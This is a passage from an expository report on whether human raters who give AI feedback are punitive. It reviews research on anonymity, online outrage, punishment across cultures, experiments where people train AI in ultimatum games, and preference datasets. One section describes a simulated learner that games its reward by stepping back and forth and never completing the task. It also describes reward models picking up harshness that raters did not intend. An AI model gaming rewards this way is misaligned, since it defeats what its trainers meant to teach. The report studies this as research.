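The two results suggest that anonymous raters take less care, which is different from wanting to punish. Neither result shows that these raters were too harsh, since an inaccurate rating can be too lenient or too harsh.

The workplace comparison is also much weaker when the target is a chatbot, because a chatbot cannot cut a rater's hours and the rater will never have to give it bad news face to face. If fear and embarrassment explain why employees give generous ratings under their own names, removing a chatbot rater's name should change the ratings very little. But raters who think the company that owns the chatbot wants good scores for it have something to lose by being severe, and anonymity could make them both harsher and more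 honest.

### Outrage on social media

Social media lets people condemn others on a vast scale. Robertson and colleagues argue that shaming somebody online rarely harms the punisher, because distance protects them from the target, and that likes and shares reward them for it. They also cite research suggesting that people feel freer online to say things they would not say in person.

*Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016), one of the largest studies of named and anonymous condemnation, analysed 532,197 comments posted over three years on 1,612 petitions on a German website. Commenters who gave their real names were more aggressive than those who stayed anonymous, the opposite of what many people expect. The researchers explain the aggression as an attempt to enforce social norms. People who believe they are defending a public good, they argue, have no reason to hide,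 and giving their names makes their protest more credible.

The commenters chose whether to give their names, and the most committed protesters may have been the most willing to sign. The study therefore can't show that adding a name makes the same person more aggressive, though it does show that much public condemnation happens without anonymity.

Approval from others helps explain why people express outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady and colleagues (2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. Experiments with 240 participants supported the view that people learn from this feedback. Users also adjusted to the habits of their networks, and feedback influenced them less in politically extreme networks, where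 outrage was common.

Most raters gain no public admiration for condemning the charger thief rather than preferring the measured reply, because they have no followers and the public never learns which answer they preferred. The closest thing they get to a like is their employer's approval, through continued work or a good agreement score. If raters learn from approval as Brady's users did, they will learn to express outrage only where their employer rewards it.

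Social media also gives a distorted picture of how harsh people are. Robertson and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of users write 97 per cent of political posts on Twitter. They also describe a rival view from Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen, who found that people are about as hostile online as they are offline and argue that the internet mainly makes hostile people more visible. Robertson and colleagues reply that this visibility still makes the online environment more hostile and gives everyone a false idea of what is normal.

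A rating task works differently from an online quarrel. Every rater has to judge the answers they are given, including people who would never join such a quarrel, and a furious rater's vote usually counts no more than a mild one. If Bor and Petersen are right, raters' behaviour depends on whom a company hires, and hiding their names would do little to change it.

### Two accounts of what anonymity does

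According to the older explanation, people usually control their hostile impulses because they fear disapproval or retaliation, and anonymity weakens that control. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo developed this idea in the 1960s under the name deindividuation, and later writers about the internet described a similar "online disinhibition effect".

According to a rival explanation, the social identity model of deindividuation effects, anonymous people think of themselves less as individuals and more as members of whichever group is on their minds. They follow that group's norms more closely rather than losing their standards. Anonymity could then make people kinder or crueller, depending on the group.

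Robert Johnson and Leslie Downing tested the two ideas in *Deindividuation and Valence of Cues* (1979). They dressed 60 women in either robes like the Ku Klux Klan's or nurses' uniforms, made some of them identifiable and others anonymous, and let them raise or lower the electric shocks that a stranger would supposedly receive. Anonymity had no overall effect, but it made the women in nurses' uniforms significantly kinder. The women in robes became only slightly harsher, which could have been chance. This result is hard to explain if anonymity simply releases aggression.

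Neither loss of restraint nor group conformity explains the petition study's result well. Loss of restraint predicts more aggression from anonymous commenters, and so does group conformity if protest was the norm on the site. The desire for credit from fellow protesters fits the result better, but raters have little opportunity to earn that kind of credit.

The two accounts make different predictions about raters. If anonymity removes restraint, raters should become harsher whenever they feel hidden, whatever their instructions, and the change should be greatest in those already angry. Many would also withdraw their ratings on reflection. Because tempers vary, raters' scores should spread further apart, and combining scores from several raters would remove part of the error.

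If anonymity strengthens conformity, its effect on ratings depends on which group the task brings to mind. Raters who see themselves as a team trained to avoid moralizing should become milder in private, while raters recruited to speak for the victims of shoplifting could become harsher. In both cases, ratings within the group should move closer together. A punitive norm would then produce a shared bias that averaging the ratings would not remove.

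## Comparisons of punishment across cultures and in the field

If raters follow the norms of whichever group they have in mind, their harshness should depend partly on where a company recruits them. Much of the lab evidence comes from students and online workers in a few countries, mainly the United States. Comparisons across societies show that people nearly everywhere will punish unfairness, but at very different rates, and disagree about which punishments are acceptable. Outside the lab, bystanders seldom confront a wrongdoer on their own.

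### Unfairness in fifteen societies

In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Henrich, McElreath and colleagues ran punishment games outside the university with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including foragers, herders, farmers and city workers. The stake in each game was a day's local wage.

The third-party game was like Fehr and Fischbacher's, but with a fixed penalty. An observer had half a day's wage and could pay a fifth of it to take three times that amount from the player who divided the stake. Observers decided whether to punish each possible split before they learned the real one, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that this inflates punishment.

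In every population, more observers punished the divider as the gift got smaller. Overall, two-thirds of observers paid to punish a divider who gave nothing. The share was about 28 per cent among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, and over 90 per cent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Victims' reactions also varied widely. In a game where the second player could reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, fewer than 15 per cent of people in five populations rejected an offer of a tenth of the stake, compared with more than 60 per cent in four others.

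People in the populations that punished most tended to give more away in a separate game in which nobody could punish them for keeping everything.

These figures describe communities, several of which share a country, and observers within each one disagreed a great deal. Differences between populations accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in how small a gift observers would tolerate, and the other 62 per cent was among members of the same population. Adding each person's sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth explained only about three percentage points more.

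### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

Some people also reject generous offers. In 6 of the 14 non-student populations that Henrich and colleagues tested, people became more likely to refuse an offer as it rose above half the stake. In two populations, about half refused even an offer of the whole stake.

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) found a related pattern among 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each token contributed earned all four members 0.4 tokens apiece, so a student always earned more by keeping it, although they would earn 32 tokens each if everyone contributed everything. After seeing one another's contributions, students could spend tokens to punish other members, who lost three tokens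 for each one spent. Nobody learned who had punished them.

Cities differed only modestly in how much students punished those who had contributed less than they had (p = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). They differed far more in antisocial punishment, which here meant punishing someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Boston had the least and Muscat the most, and in some cities students punished generous members as harshly as selfish ones. Groups cooperated much less in cities with more antisocial punishment. Average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens.

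Revenge explains part of this. Students who had just lost tokens punished cooperators more in the next round, an effect that was clear in seven of the cities. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives: a wish to finish ahead, resentment of people who make others look selfish, dislike of anyone who departs from the norm, and distrust of strangers in societies where people deal mainly with a close circle. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging. These correlations come from a small number of places and don't establish the cause.

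Most of these motives arise among members of a group, but a rater is outside the conversation. In *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, Bone, Silva and Raihani (2014) let 210 American observers punish any or all of four players for one fixed fee. The observers punished 36 per cent of the selfish players and only 1 or 2 per cent of the cooperative ones, and they never singled out a cooperator. This fits the idea that antisocial punishment arises mainly between rivals. But students in Boston rarely punished cooperators even as members of the group, so an American sample is weak evidence of how outside observers behave where antisocial punishment is common.

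### American and Indian online workers

Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016), in *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. These workers resemble raters more closely than students do. One player could take 20 cents from another, who could then pay 10 cents to remove 30 cents from the first player's earnings. The potential punishers included 962 people in the United States and 176 in India.

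The researchers describe punishment of partners who had taken nothing as "an order of magnitude higher" among the Indian participants, or about ten times as common. The exact multiple is uncertain, because when one rate is close to zero, a few people can change the ratio greatly. When the same researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment, they found that 16 per cent of Indian participants and 3 per cent of Americans had punished such partners, a ratio of about five to one. Both percentages have wide margins of error.

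The gap between Indian and American participants was much smaller when the partner had stolen. If the thief ended up no richer than the victim, 11 per cent of Americans and 19 per cent of Indians punished. If the thief ended up richer, 27 and 50 per cent did. Indian participants were about twice as likely as Americans to punish a theft, but several times as likely to punish somebody who had done nothing.

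Confused players might punish at random, which could produce this pattern. The researchers think this unlikely because everyone had answered three comprehension questions correctly and had seen pictures of the payoffs, but participants could still have been careless later. The money may also have meant more to the Indian participants, but that could have made them either more reluctant to spend it or angrier about losing it.

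Differences in recruitment are harder to rule out. Indians who take online tasks may differ from other Indians in ways that American workers don't differ from other Americans, and the researchers accept that this could explain the result. Because the experiment compares two groups of workers on one platform, its result can't be generalized to either country. A company that hires through a similar platform still has reason to take the result seriously, because it would be hiring from groups like these.

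The researchers favour rivalry as the explanation, the motive that Raihani and Bshary emphasize, because it gives people a reason to punish innocent partners as well as guilty ones. The game had only one round, so participants could not have been taking revenge for earlier punishment. The researchers add that the Indian participants may have been more punitive overall, which would make antisocial punishment a by-product.

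*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model to estimate separately how often people punish cooperation in particular and how often they punish whatever their partner has done, perhaps to vent an unrelated frustration. The same distinction matters for ratings. A developer can detect high rater severity, the tendency to mark down every answer, by looking at answers that have nothing to do with wrongdoing, but a rater who is harsh only about thieves will look normal on those answers.

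### Which responses people consider appropriate

Most of these games offer only one punishment, the loss of money, whereas a chatbot can recommend many. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people how appropriate various responses to someone's behaviour would be. The scenarios included a person depleting a shared resource and a person listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Ratings ran from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate).

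| Response to the violation | Average rating | Correlation with a country's median income |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | +0.45 |
| Making an angry remark | 2.61 | −0.36 |
| Gossiping about the person | 2.40 | +0.58 |
| Avoiding the person in future | 2.02 | −0.37 |
| Confronting the person physically | 1.80 | −0.67 |

The figure for physical confrontation comes from different scenarios, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. People almost everywhere agreed that worse behaviour justified stronger disapproval, but they disagreed on the best response. People in 31 countries favoured doing nothing, while those in the other 26 favoured an angry remark.

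Countries also could not be ranked from lenient to harsh, because where people were more accepting of physical confrontation, they were also more accepting of avoidance but less accepting of gossip. If a user complains about the flatmate who takes money from the shared jar, a rater from a country where gossip is more accepted might prefer an answer that suggests warning the other flatmates, while a rater from elsewhere might prefer one that suggests having nothing more to do with the thief. Neither preference is obviously more punitive, but a developer who counted only calls for exclusion as condemning would record the second rater as harsher.

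The study is a limited guide to severity because its participants were convenience samples and most of the violations were minor. Eriksson and colleagues also adjusted each person's ratings to remove habits such as scoring everything high, so the results are better for showing which responses people prefer than for ranking countries by overall harshness. But the differences between countries seem fairly stable, since ratings differed much less between cities in the same country and between students and non-students.

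A society can be strict about one kind of wrong and relaxed about another. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China about everyday incivility. Chinese participants judged uncivil people more immoral than British participants did, and exerted more social control over them. Yet in the experiments in 16 cities, Chengdu and Nottingham were both among the five with the least antisocial punishment.

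### What ethnographers have recorded

Surveys and games don't show what people do when a neighbour actually steals or commits adultery. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies of real disputes that give different impressions of the role of third parties. Wiessner analysed 333 customary court cases among Enga farmers in Papua New Guinea and found that third parties often played an important part, mainly by repairing relationships. Singh and Garfield examined 444 verified wrongs among the Mentawai of Indonesia and found no evidence that third parties punished anyone. Victims and other aggrieved people demanded the penalties, and outsiders often mediated.

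In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues challenge the view that third-party punishment is rare in small societies. Coders read 3,961 passages from ethnographies of 60 largely non-industrial societies. The team estimates that third parties punished in about 94 per cent of these societies and victims in about 67 per cent.

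These percentages measure whether a practice exists, not how often bystanders punish, and two confirmed passages were enough to count a society. The team had searched for passages indexed under headings such as offences and the execution of justice, and ethnographers are more likely to write down a public beating than a decision not to punish. In the Mentawai study, researchers started from the wrongs and asked what followed, which is a better way to measure frequency, but the study covers only one people.

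The findings also conflict less than they appear to, because most of the punishment in the 60 societies was collective and had the community's approval. Among the Saramaka of Suriname, for example, a husband whose wife has committed adultery may take the matter to her lineage, which may authorize a beating or help him obtain a payment, though some lineages prefer to do nothing. A rater who chooses the condemning reply to the charger thief does so without consulting anyone who knows the offender. Communal punishment is nearly universal, but this is poor evidence that individuals everywhere want to punish strangers.

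### Strangers on a railway platform

Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, staged littering in front of 404 passengers waiting alone at the two largest stations in Cologne. A woman working for the researchers threw either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish onto the platform. About 15 per cent of passengers confronted her. They were no more likely to confront her over the bag than over the cup, even though people surveyed at the same stations thought the bag was worse and more deserving of a reprimand.

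Fear explains much of this silence. Among people who said the littering would bother them but they would not object, 54 per cent of those asked about the cup and 67 per cent of those asked about the bag feared retaliation. People apparently expected someone who dropped more rubbish to be more dangerous to criticize.

In half of the trials the woman also dropped some books a few seconds after littering, which gave passengers a safer way to punish her: they could withhold help. About 12 per cent helped her pick the books up, compared with 43 per cent in an earlier experiment at the same place in which nobody had littered. The difference suggests that roughly 30 passengers in every 100 withheld help because of the litter, about three times as many as confronted her in those trials. Some may have used the litter as an excuse to avoid the effort, but the result is consistent with more passengers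 wanting to punish her than were willing to confront her.

### Whether laboratory punishment reflects ordinary life

Researchers disagree about what the games show. Henrich and colleagues think people's willingness to pay to punish others in anonymous, one-off encounters might explain how large groups of strangers cooperate. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby was wary of drawing such broad conclusions from the games. In remarks reported by the British Psychological Society, he said that anonymous punishment would have been "rare to nonexistent" in the small groups in which humans evolved, so people could not have adapted to it.

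A more practical criticism is that the games treat very different acts as the same. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* reports that people choose between direct and indirect punishment by considering the risk of retaliation and the benefit of changing the offender's behaviour, and that their emotions also affect the choice. A game in which players can punish only by deducting money leaves out that choice. It also leaves out the family ties, friendships and institutions that shape punishment in the ethnographic record.

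For AI ratings, the useful comparison is between each setting and the conditions in which raters work. Tooby's objection concerns the origin of anonymous punishment, but raters do judge strangers anonymously, whatever the origin of the habit. They are also as safe from retaliation as players in the laboratory. The low rate of confrontation in Cologne is therefore a weak reason to expect lenient ratings. A passenger who kept quiet out of fear would not have that reason to reject a condemning answer when rating. Without that fear, raters might also respond more strongly to serious wrongs than the passengers did.

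The field evidence does weaken a different argument, that people who condemn others on a screen are expressing the standards they live by. A rater might prefer an answer that urges the user to confront a litterer, yet say nothing to one on a station platform. A user who follows that advice takes a risk the rater would have avoided.

### Hiring raters from a few countries

A company that moves its rating work to another country could change how harsh its ratings are, even if it keeps the same instructions. None of the studies above asked people to label AI output, so separate evidence is needed on whether national differences appear in that work. The studies do suggest that any change would depend on the subject. A correction based on how differently two groups punish theft could be far too small for cases where nobody did anything wrong, and irrelevant to whether an answer should recommend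 gossip or avoidance.

A developer cannot find a neutral level of harshness by choosing a country. American participants rarely punished cooperators in these experiments, which puts them at one end of a range. Treating them as the baseline would define every other group's judgements as errors. Raters who seem harsh to users in Boston might seem lenient to users elsewhere, which also affects how much weight each group should get.

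Nationality is also a poor way to select individual raters. In Bone and colleagues' study, half of the Indian workers chose not to punish even a thief who had ended up richer than they were, while more than a quarter of the Americans did punish. A company that excluded Indian applicants to get milder ratings would turn away many lenient people and still hire many severe ones.

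## Experiments with people who train or label for AI

In a bargaining game, people are more willing to give up money to reject an unfair offer when they believe that an AI will learn from their choices. This is the most direct evidence so far that training an AI triggers the urge to punish, but the result could have other explanations. Labelling experiments show that training data can be harsh even when nobody wants to punish anyone.

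### Rejecting unfair offers to train an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Rejecting a $2 offer costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, so researchers often treat rejection as punishment.

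In the first experiment, 213 people from Prolific, a website for paid research, played 24 rounds as responders. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from people in another experiment. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. The other 103 heard nothing about training. In every round, the 110 trainers also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI".

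The trainers rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, but were no more likely to reject fair ones. This could have been an investment, since the trainers expected to face the same AI again, with a bonus three times as large, and could gain by teaching it to be generous.

The second experiment therefore added a group who knew that only other people would encounter the AI they trained. These participants rejected unfair offers about as often as those who trained an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected more of these offers than the control group did. The effect sizes below are calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes.

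| Experiment | Who would meet the trained AI | Trainers | Control group | Increase in rejection of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The trainer | 110 | 103 | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Second | The trainer | 127 | 101 | 0.62 standard deviations |
| Second | Other people only | 107 | 101 | 0.69 standard deviations |

All three differences are statistically significant. Their size is less certain, because the same instructions produced a much larger effect in the second experiment than in the first. Trainers in the second experiment also rejected more offers of $4, which the researchers had classed as fair.

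Rejecting an offer cost participants very little. They received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $2 cost them ten cents if the computer drew that round, and less than half a cent on average. Treiman and her co-authors accept that people might stop training the AI to be fair if more money were at stake. The small sums make the experiments a better guide to raters, who lose no money by giving a low rating.

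Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) extended the work to five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a report from the researchers' own university, Washington University in St. Louis. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes a version in which no participant would ever meet the trained AI, with much the same results.

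The researchers also invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI in the first session continued to reject unfair offers more often. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the first session lasted about five minutes and the second took place two or three days later.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. If so, raters who learn to be severe on one project could stay severe on the next, even under different instructions. But participants may also have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent, or may have decided while training the AI that low offers were not worth accepting.

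### Punishment, teaching or an audience

Participants rejected more offers when they were training AI, and each rejection took money from the proposer. But they may not have wanted to punish anyone, and the experiments differ from rating in important ways.

The participants were victims of the unfair offers, so their rejections were second-party punishment. Most raters are third parties, and in Pedersen's experiment witnesses punished much less than victims did. The results may therefore exaggerate how strongly training an AI would affect raters.

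The experiments also can't show whether anonymity makes trainers harsher, because the trainers and the control group came from the same website and were equally anonymous to one another and to the researchers. The difference between the two groups must come from something else, such as what they knew about training.

The main alternative to punishment as an explanation is that participants were teaching the AI. Rejecting an offer was the only way to tell the AI that the offer was unacceptable, so even a participant who felt no anger would have had to reject it. Treiman and colleagues favour this interpretation and describe their participants as motivated to make AI fair. They also suggest that participants may have had a less generous motive, training the AI well for others in the hope that others would do the same for them.

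The researchers did not ask participants why they rejected offers. Kool, one of them, told WashU that participants might not have been thinking about the future, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. To separate teaching from punishment, researchers could let participants mark an offer as unfair without cancelling the payment. Participants who only wanted to teach would mark the offer and keep the money, while those who wanted to punish the proposer would still reject it.

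Participants also had to guess what their rejections would teach the AI, because the researchers never explained how it would learn. Treiman and colleagues predict that people would become more punitive if told that the AI was trying to maximize its own earnings. A rejection would then deprive the AI of something it was built to pursue, so punishing it would be a sensible way to teach it.

Another problem is that only the trainers saw the picture of the webcam, which might have made them feel watched. In Kurzban's experiments, a single onlooker was enough to increase punishment. The researchers later removed the picture, and GovTech reports that trainers still gave up money to make the AI fairer, so the picture is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But people who know that an AI will learn from their choices also know that somebody will collect those choices, and that alone may make them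 feel watched.

A later study gives some reason to doubt that explanation too. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let participants decide whether to contribute their choices to AI training and whether to read an explanation of how the AI would use them. Most agreed to contribute, but most didn't read the explanation. Participants who agreed without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A feeling of being watched should have affected both groups, because both knew that an AI would learn from what they did.

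This comparison is limited because participants decided whether to read about how an AI would use their choices, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, participants spent about as long on short explanations as on detailed ones, and changed their behaviour about as much after either.

If awareness matters only when people think about it, the effect should be strongest among paid raters, who have to study instructions about the model they are training. Users who click thumbs-down in their own chats probably resemble the participants who agreed without reading. They may know that a company could train on their clicks, but have little reason to think about it while clicking.

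### Showing an AI how to punish

In the 2023 experiments, the AI was supposed to learn how to make offers, so a rejection could teach it to be generous. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) instead told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to offers, which the participants themselves or other people would make in a later session. A rejection now showed the AI how to punish by rejecting offers.

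The change also reversed the trainer's financial interest. Someone who accepted low offers would earn money immediately and teach the AI to accept them too. When that person later offered the AI $2 out of $10, it would accept, leaving them $8. A trainer who rejected low offers would lose money in the first session and face a more demanding AI in the second.

Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers. The researchers infer that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. The choices are evidence against the idea that trainers calculate how to profit. They are weaker evidence of intuition, because a person could think carefully and decide that an AI should refuse an unfair offer.

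If the rejections were impulsive, the AI may have learned from choices that the trainers would not endorse on reflection. Researchers could test this by giving some trainers a time limit and making others wait before choosing, or by asking all of them to review their choices later.

These studies are about the people who trained the AI. The 2023 paper does not report the later session in which participants encountered the AI. According to the paper, that session was mainly meant to give them a reason to care about the training. An AI that copied the rejections exactly would refuse more unfair offers than one trained on the control group's choices. The effect on a chatbot is much harder to predict, because a chatbot must generalize from ratings of text to situations that no rater saw.

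### Rewards and punishments as messages

If people reject offers in order to teach, the learner has to interpret a rejection as the teacher meant it. The cognitive scientist Mark Ho (not the Chien-Ju Ho of the ultimatum experiments) studied this problem with Fiery Cushman and other colleagues in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

A teacher can use rewards and punishments as incentives, set so that the learner gets the most reward by behaving correctly. A teacher can also use them as messages, where a reward means "yes, like that" and a punishment means "no, not that", and expect the learner to work out what the task is.

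Ho and his colleagues asked people to teach simulated learners by rewarding and punishing their moves. In one task, a cartoon dog had to follow a path to a door without walking through a garden. People strongly tended to use their feedback to communicate whether a move was correct. They would praise the dog for a good move even if that move just undid a bad one.

This makes sense to a person but can mislead a machine that only tries to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose a teacher gives the dog two points for each step towards the door and takes away one point for each step back. A dog that walks three steps to the door earns six points and the lesson ends. A dog that keeps stepping forward and back gains one point each round, so after seven rounds it has more points than the first dog. A machine that maximises points would therefore keep going back and forth and never reach the door.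 A learner that treated the points as messages would understand that it should go forward and stop going back.

A chatbot usually receives one rating for a whole answer, so it can't exploit this loop within a single comparison. It can still learn something the rater didn't mean. A rater might choose the condemning reply to the charger thief to convey that a chatbot should not make light of theft. The reward model then learns to score everything that distinguishes that reply more highly, including the demand for the heaviest sentence, which is harsher than what the rater meant to convey.

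Exaggeration creates a similar problem. A rater who gives an otherwise good answer the lowest possible score because of one flippant remark may be trying to make the fault obvious. A human colleague would probably understand this, but the score gives a reward model no information that the rest of the answer was fine. Ho's experiments make this kind of misunderstanding plausible, but they did not involve moral condemnation or language models and don't show how often it happens in ratings. They also make teaching a more credible explanation of the ultimatum results, since people seem to use punishment to communicate even when a machine is supposed to learn from it.

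### Harsh labels without a wish to punish

Developers also pay people to label material for classifiers, models that sort items into categories such as permitted and forbidden. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that how harsh these labels are can depend on whether the developer asks labelers about facts or about rules.

The researchers wrote four simple codes of conduct, each prohibiting three features, and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group of workers said whether each feature was present in an item, without seeing the code. If a worker said yes to any of the three, the researchers recorded a violation. Another group read the code, decided whether the item violated it, and then selected the features that justified their decision.

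The two methods should give the same answer, because each rule depends only on the three features. Each dataset contained 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item under each method. The questions about features produced more violation labels, and the last column of the table shows the difference as an average share of workers.

| Dataset | Items | What the rule imitates | One relevant feature | Extra violations |
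|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photographs of outfits | An office or school dress code | High skin exposure | Under 8 percentage points |
| Meal | Photographs of food | A school meal policy | High sugar content | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet | Photographs of dogs | A code for pets in an apartment building | Large size | 15 to 20 points |
| Comment | Short texts from a discussion forum | Guidelines for online comments | Obscene language | Under 8 points |

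The averages don't show how much the results varied between items. The two methods gave significantly different results for only 3.5 per cent of the comments, but for 37.8 per cent of the meals, and for 63 per cent of the meals whose features workers often disagreed about. Deciding that a suit meets a dress code takes little judgement, so the wording of the question matters most in borderline cases.

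Workers who saw only the features might have lacked context, since an outfit that seems modest at a party could seem revealing in an office. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this by telling another group about the setting but not the rule, and the gap remained. Whether workers gave their verdict before or after considering the features also made no significant difference, nor did asking about compliance instead of violation.

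The researchers suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when they had to decide whether someone had broken a rule. A worker who wrongly calls a dog large only misdescribes the dog, but one who wrongly says that it breaks the building's rules could, if the case were real, make somebody lose their home or pet. People may therefore want stronger evidence before they accuse anyone.

The difference carried over into models trained on the labels. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each type of label and tested them on new items. They treated the judgements of people who had seen the rule as the correct answers. In all four datasets, the models trained on answers to questions about features were less accurate and more likely to report a violation where those people saw none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the labels, or discarding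 50 to 95 per cent of the data, would have caused.

Unlike the ultimatum experiments, this study traces harshness from the people who label the data to the model that learns from their labels. But it covers classifiers rather than chatbots, and minor invented rules rather than serious wrongs. All of the workers came from one platform, and people elsewhere might be less inclined to give the benefit of the doubt.

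Workers were harsher when asked only for facts than when asked for a judgement, which fits poorly with the hypothesis that making moral judgements brings out a desire to punish. The severity came from the developer's decision to treat every reported feature as a violation, a fault that better question wording could reduce.

A developer could make a similar mistake when training a chatbot. The developer might ask raters whether a user's message admits to a crime, then train the model to give a legal warning whenever most of them say yes. The person who took the charger would get the warning because their message plainly describes a theft. If the developer had asked the same raters whether this person needed a warning, many might have said no.

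### Whether people want to punish AI itself

Raters might also want to punish the chatbot. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the evidence and finds very little research on the public's desire to punish AI. There is more evidence that people blame AI systems for harm, though they usually blame a human more for doing the same thing.

The few studies that asked people directly about punishing AI found mixed feelings. In work by Lima and colleagues that the review describes, participants said they wanted to punish AI systems that had caused harm. They did not expect punishment to work as retribution or to deter the AI from repeating its mistakes, but thought it might help reform the AI. A low rating fits this idea of punishment well, since the rating is meant to change how the model behaves.

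People can also punish a machine on impulse and later see little point in it. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, which Ungless and colleagues also discuss, a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a fund. The participants gave up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's share, but later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. An angry rater might likewise give a chatbot a low score and later struggle to justify it.

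People show little sign of punishing AI more severely than they punish one another. In the 2023 ultimatum experiments, participants treated offers from AI and from people much the same. Treiman and colleagues note that most earlier studies had found people more willing to accept unfair offers from AI than from people, although one found the opposite.

A much larger experiment found a tiny difference. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes made decisions for one of the players. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer that people would accept averaged 4.17 when ChatGPT made the offer and 4.12 when a person did. ChatGPT was acting for a real participant who would receive the money, so rejecting its offer also punished a person. The result is therefore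 weak evidence of how people treat an AI that represents nobody.

If raters do punish chatbots, the effect on a model's values depends on what made the raters angry. A rater who marks down an answer for lecturing them is teaching the model to lecture less, which would make it gentler towards users. If raters were instead angry that a chatbot had been too friendly to a thief, their low scores could teach it to be sterner.

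The effect of a rater's grudge also depends on the rating format. A general grudge against chatbots shouldn't affect which of two answers a rater chooses, because the rater dislikes both. It can affect ratings of single answers, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Ungless and colleagues suggest that giving people a structured way to express social sanctions, such as ridicule, could improve the data that models learn from. That would work only if each sanction were tied to the answer that earned it. A user who is still angry about a false accusation three messages earlier may click thumbs-down on a good apology, and the model would learn to apologize less.

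## What preference datasets reveal about raters

Published preference datasets record what people chose when no researcher was testing how punitive they were. On one of the best-known voting sites, anonymous volunteers mark answers down for refusing, even when the request is harmful. This is evidence against the idea that anonymous feedback is punitive in general. These datasets can't show whether raters like condemnation, because the answers in them seldom differ in how much they condemn.

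### Extracting preferences from pairs of answers

To learn what a dataset rewards, researchers usually pick a trait, such as politeness, and test whether raters prefer answers that have it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a method that doesn't require researchers to guess the traits in advance.

The method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, for instance that one "refuses user's request". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only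 if the results match the feature.

The last step estimates how each feature affects the choice between answers A and B:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the two replies to the charger thief are equally long and would otherwise be equally popular. If the condemning reply scored one unit higher on lecturing, and β for lecturing were 0.5, that reply would win about 62 per cent of the time. Movva and colleagues convert their estimates of β into percentage-point changes in a reply's win rate at equal length.

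On average, these features achieved 67 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss a good deal of what drives people's choices. The estimates are also correlations, so a feature might only accompany the real reason for a choice, though a reward model can learn the feature either way.

### Refusals in volunteers' and paid workers' choices

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. One comes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where anonymous volunteers enter a prompt and vote between two models' answers. Another is HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. Its raters included paid workers from Mechanical Turk and the freelance marketplace Upwork, according to Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*. The table also includes PRISM, whose organizers encouraged participants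 to discuss contentious subjects, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training.

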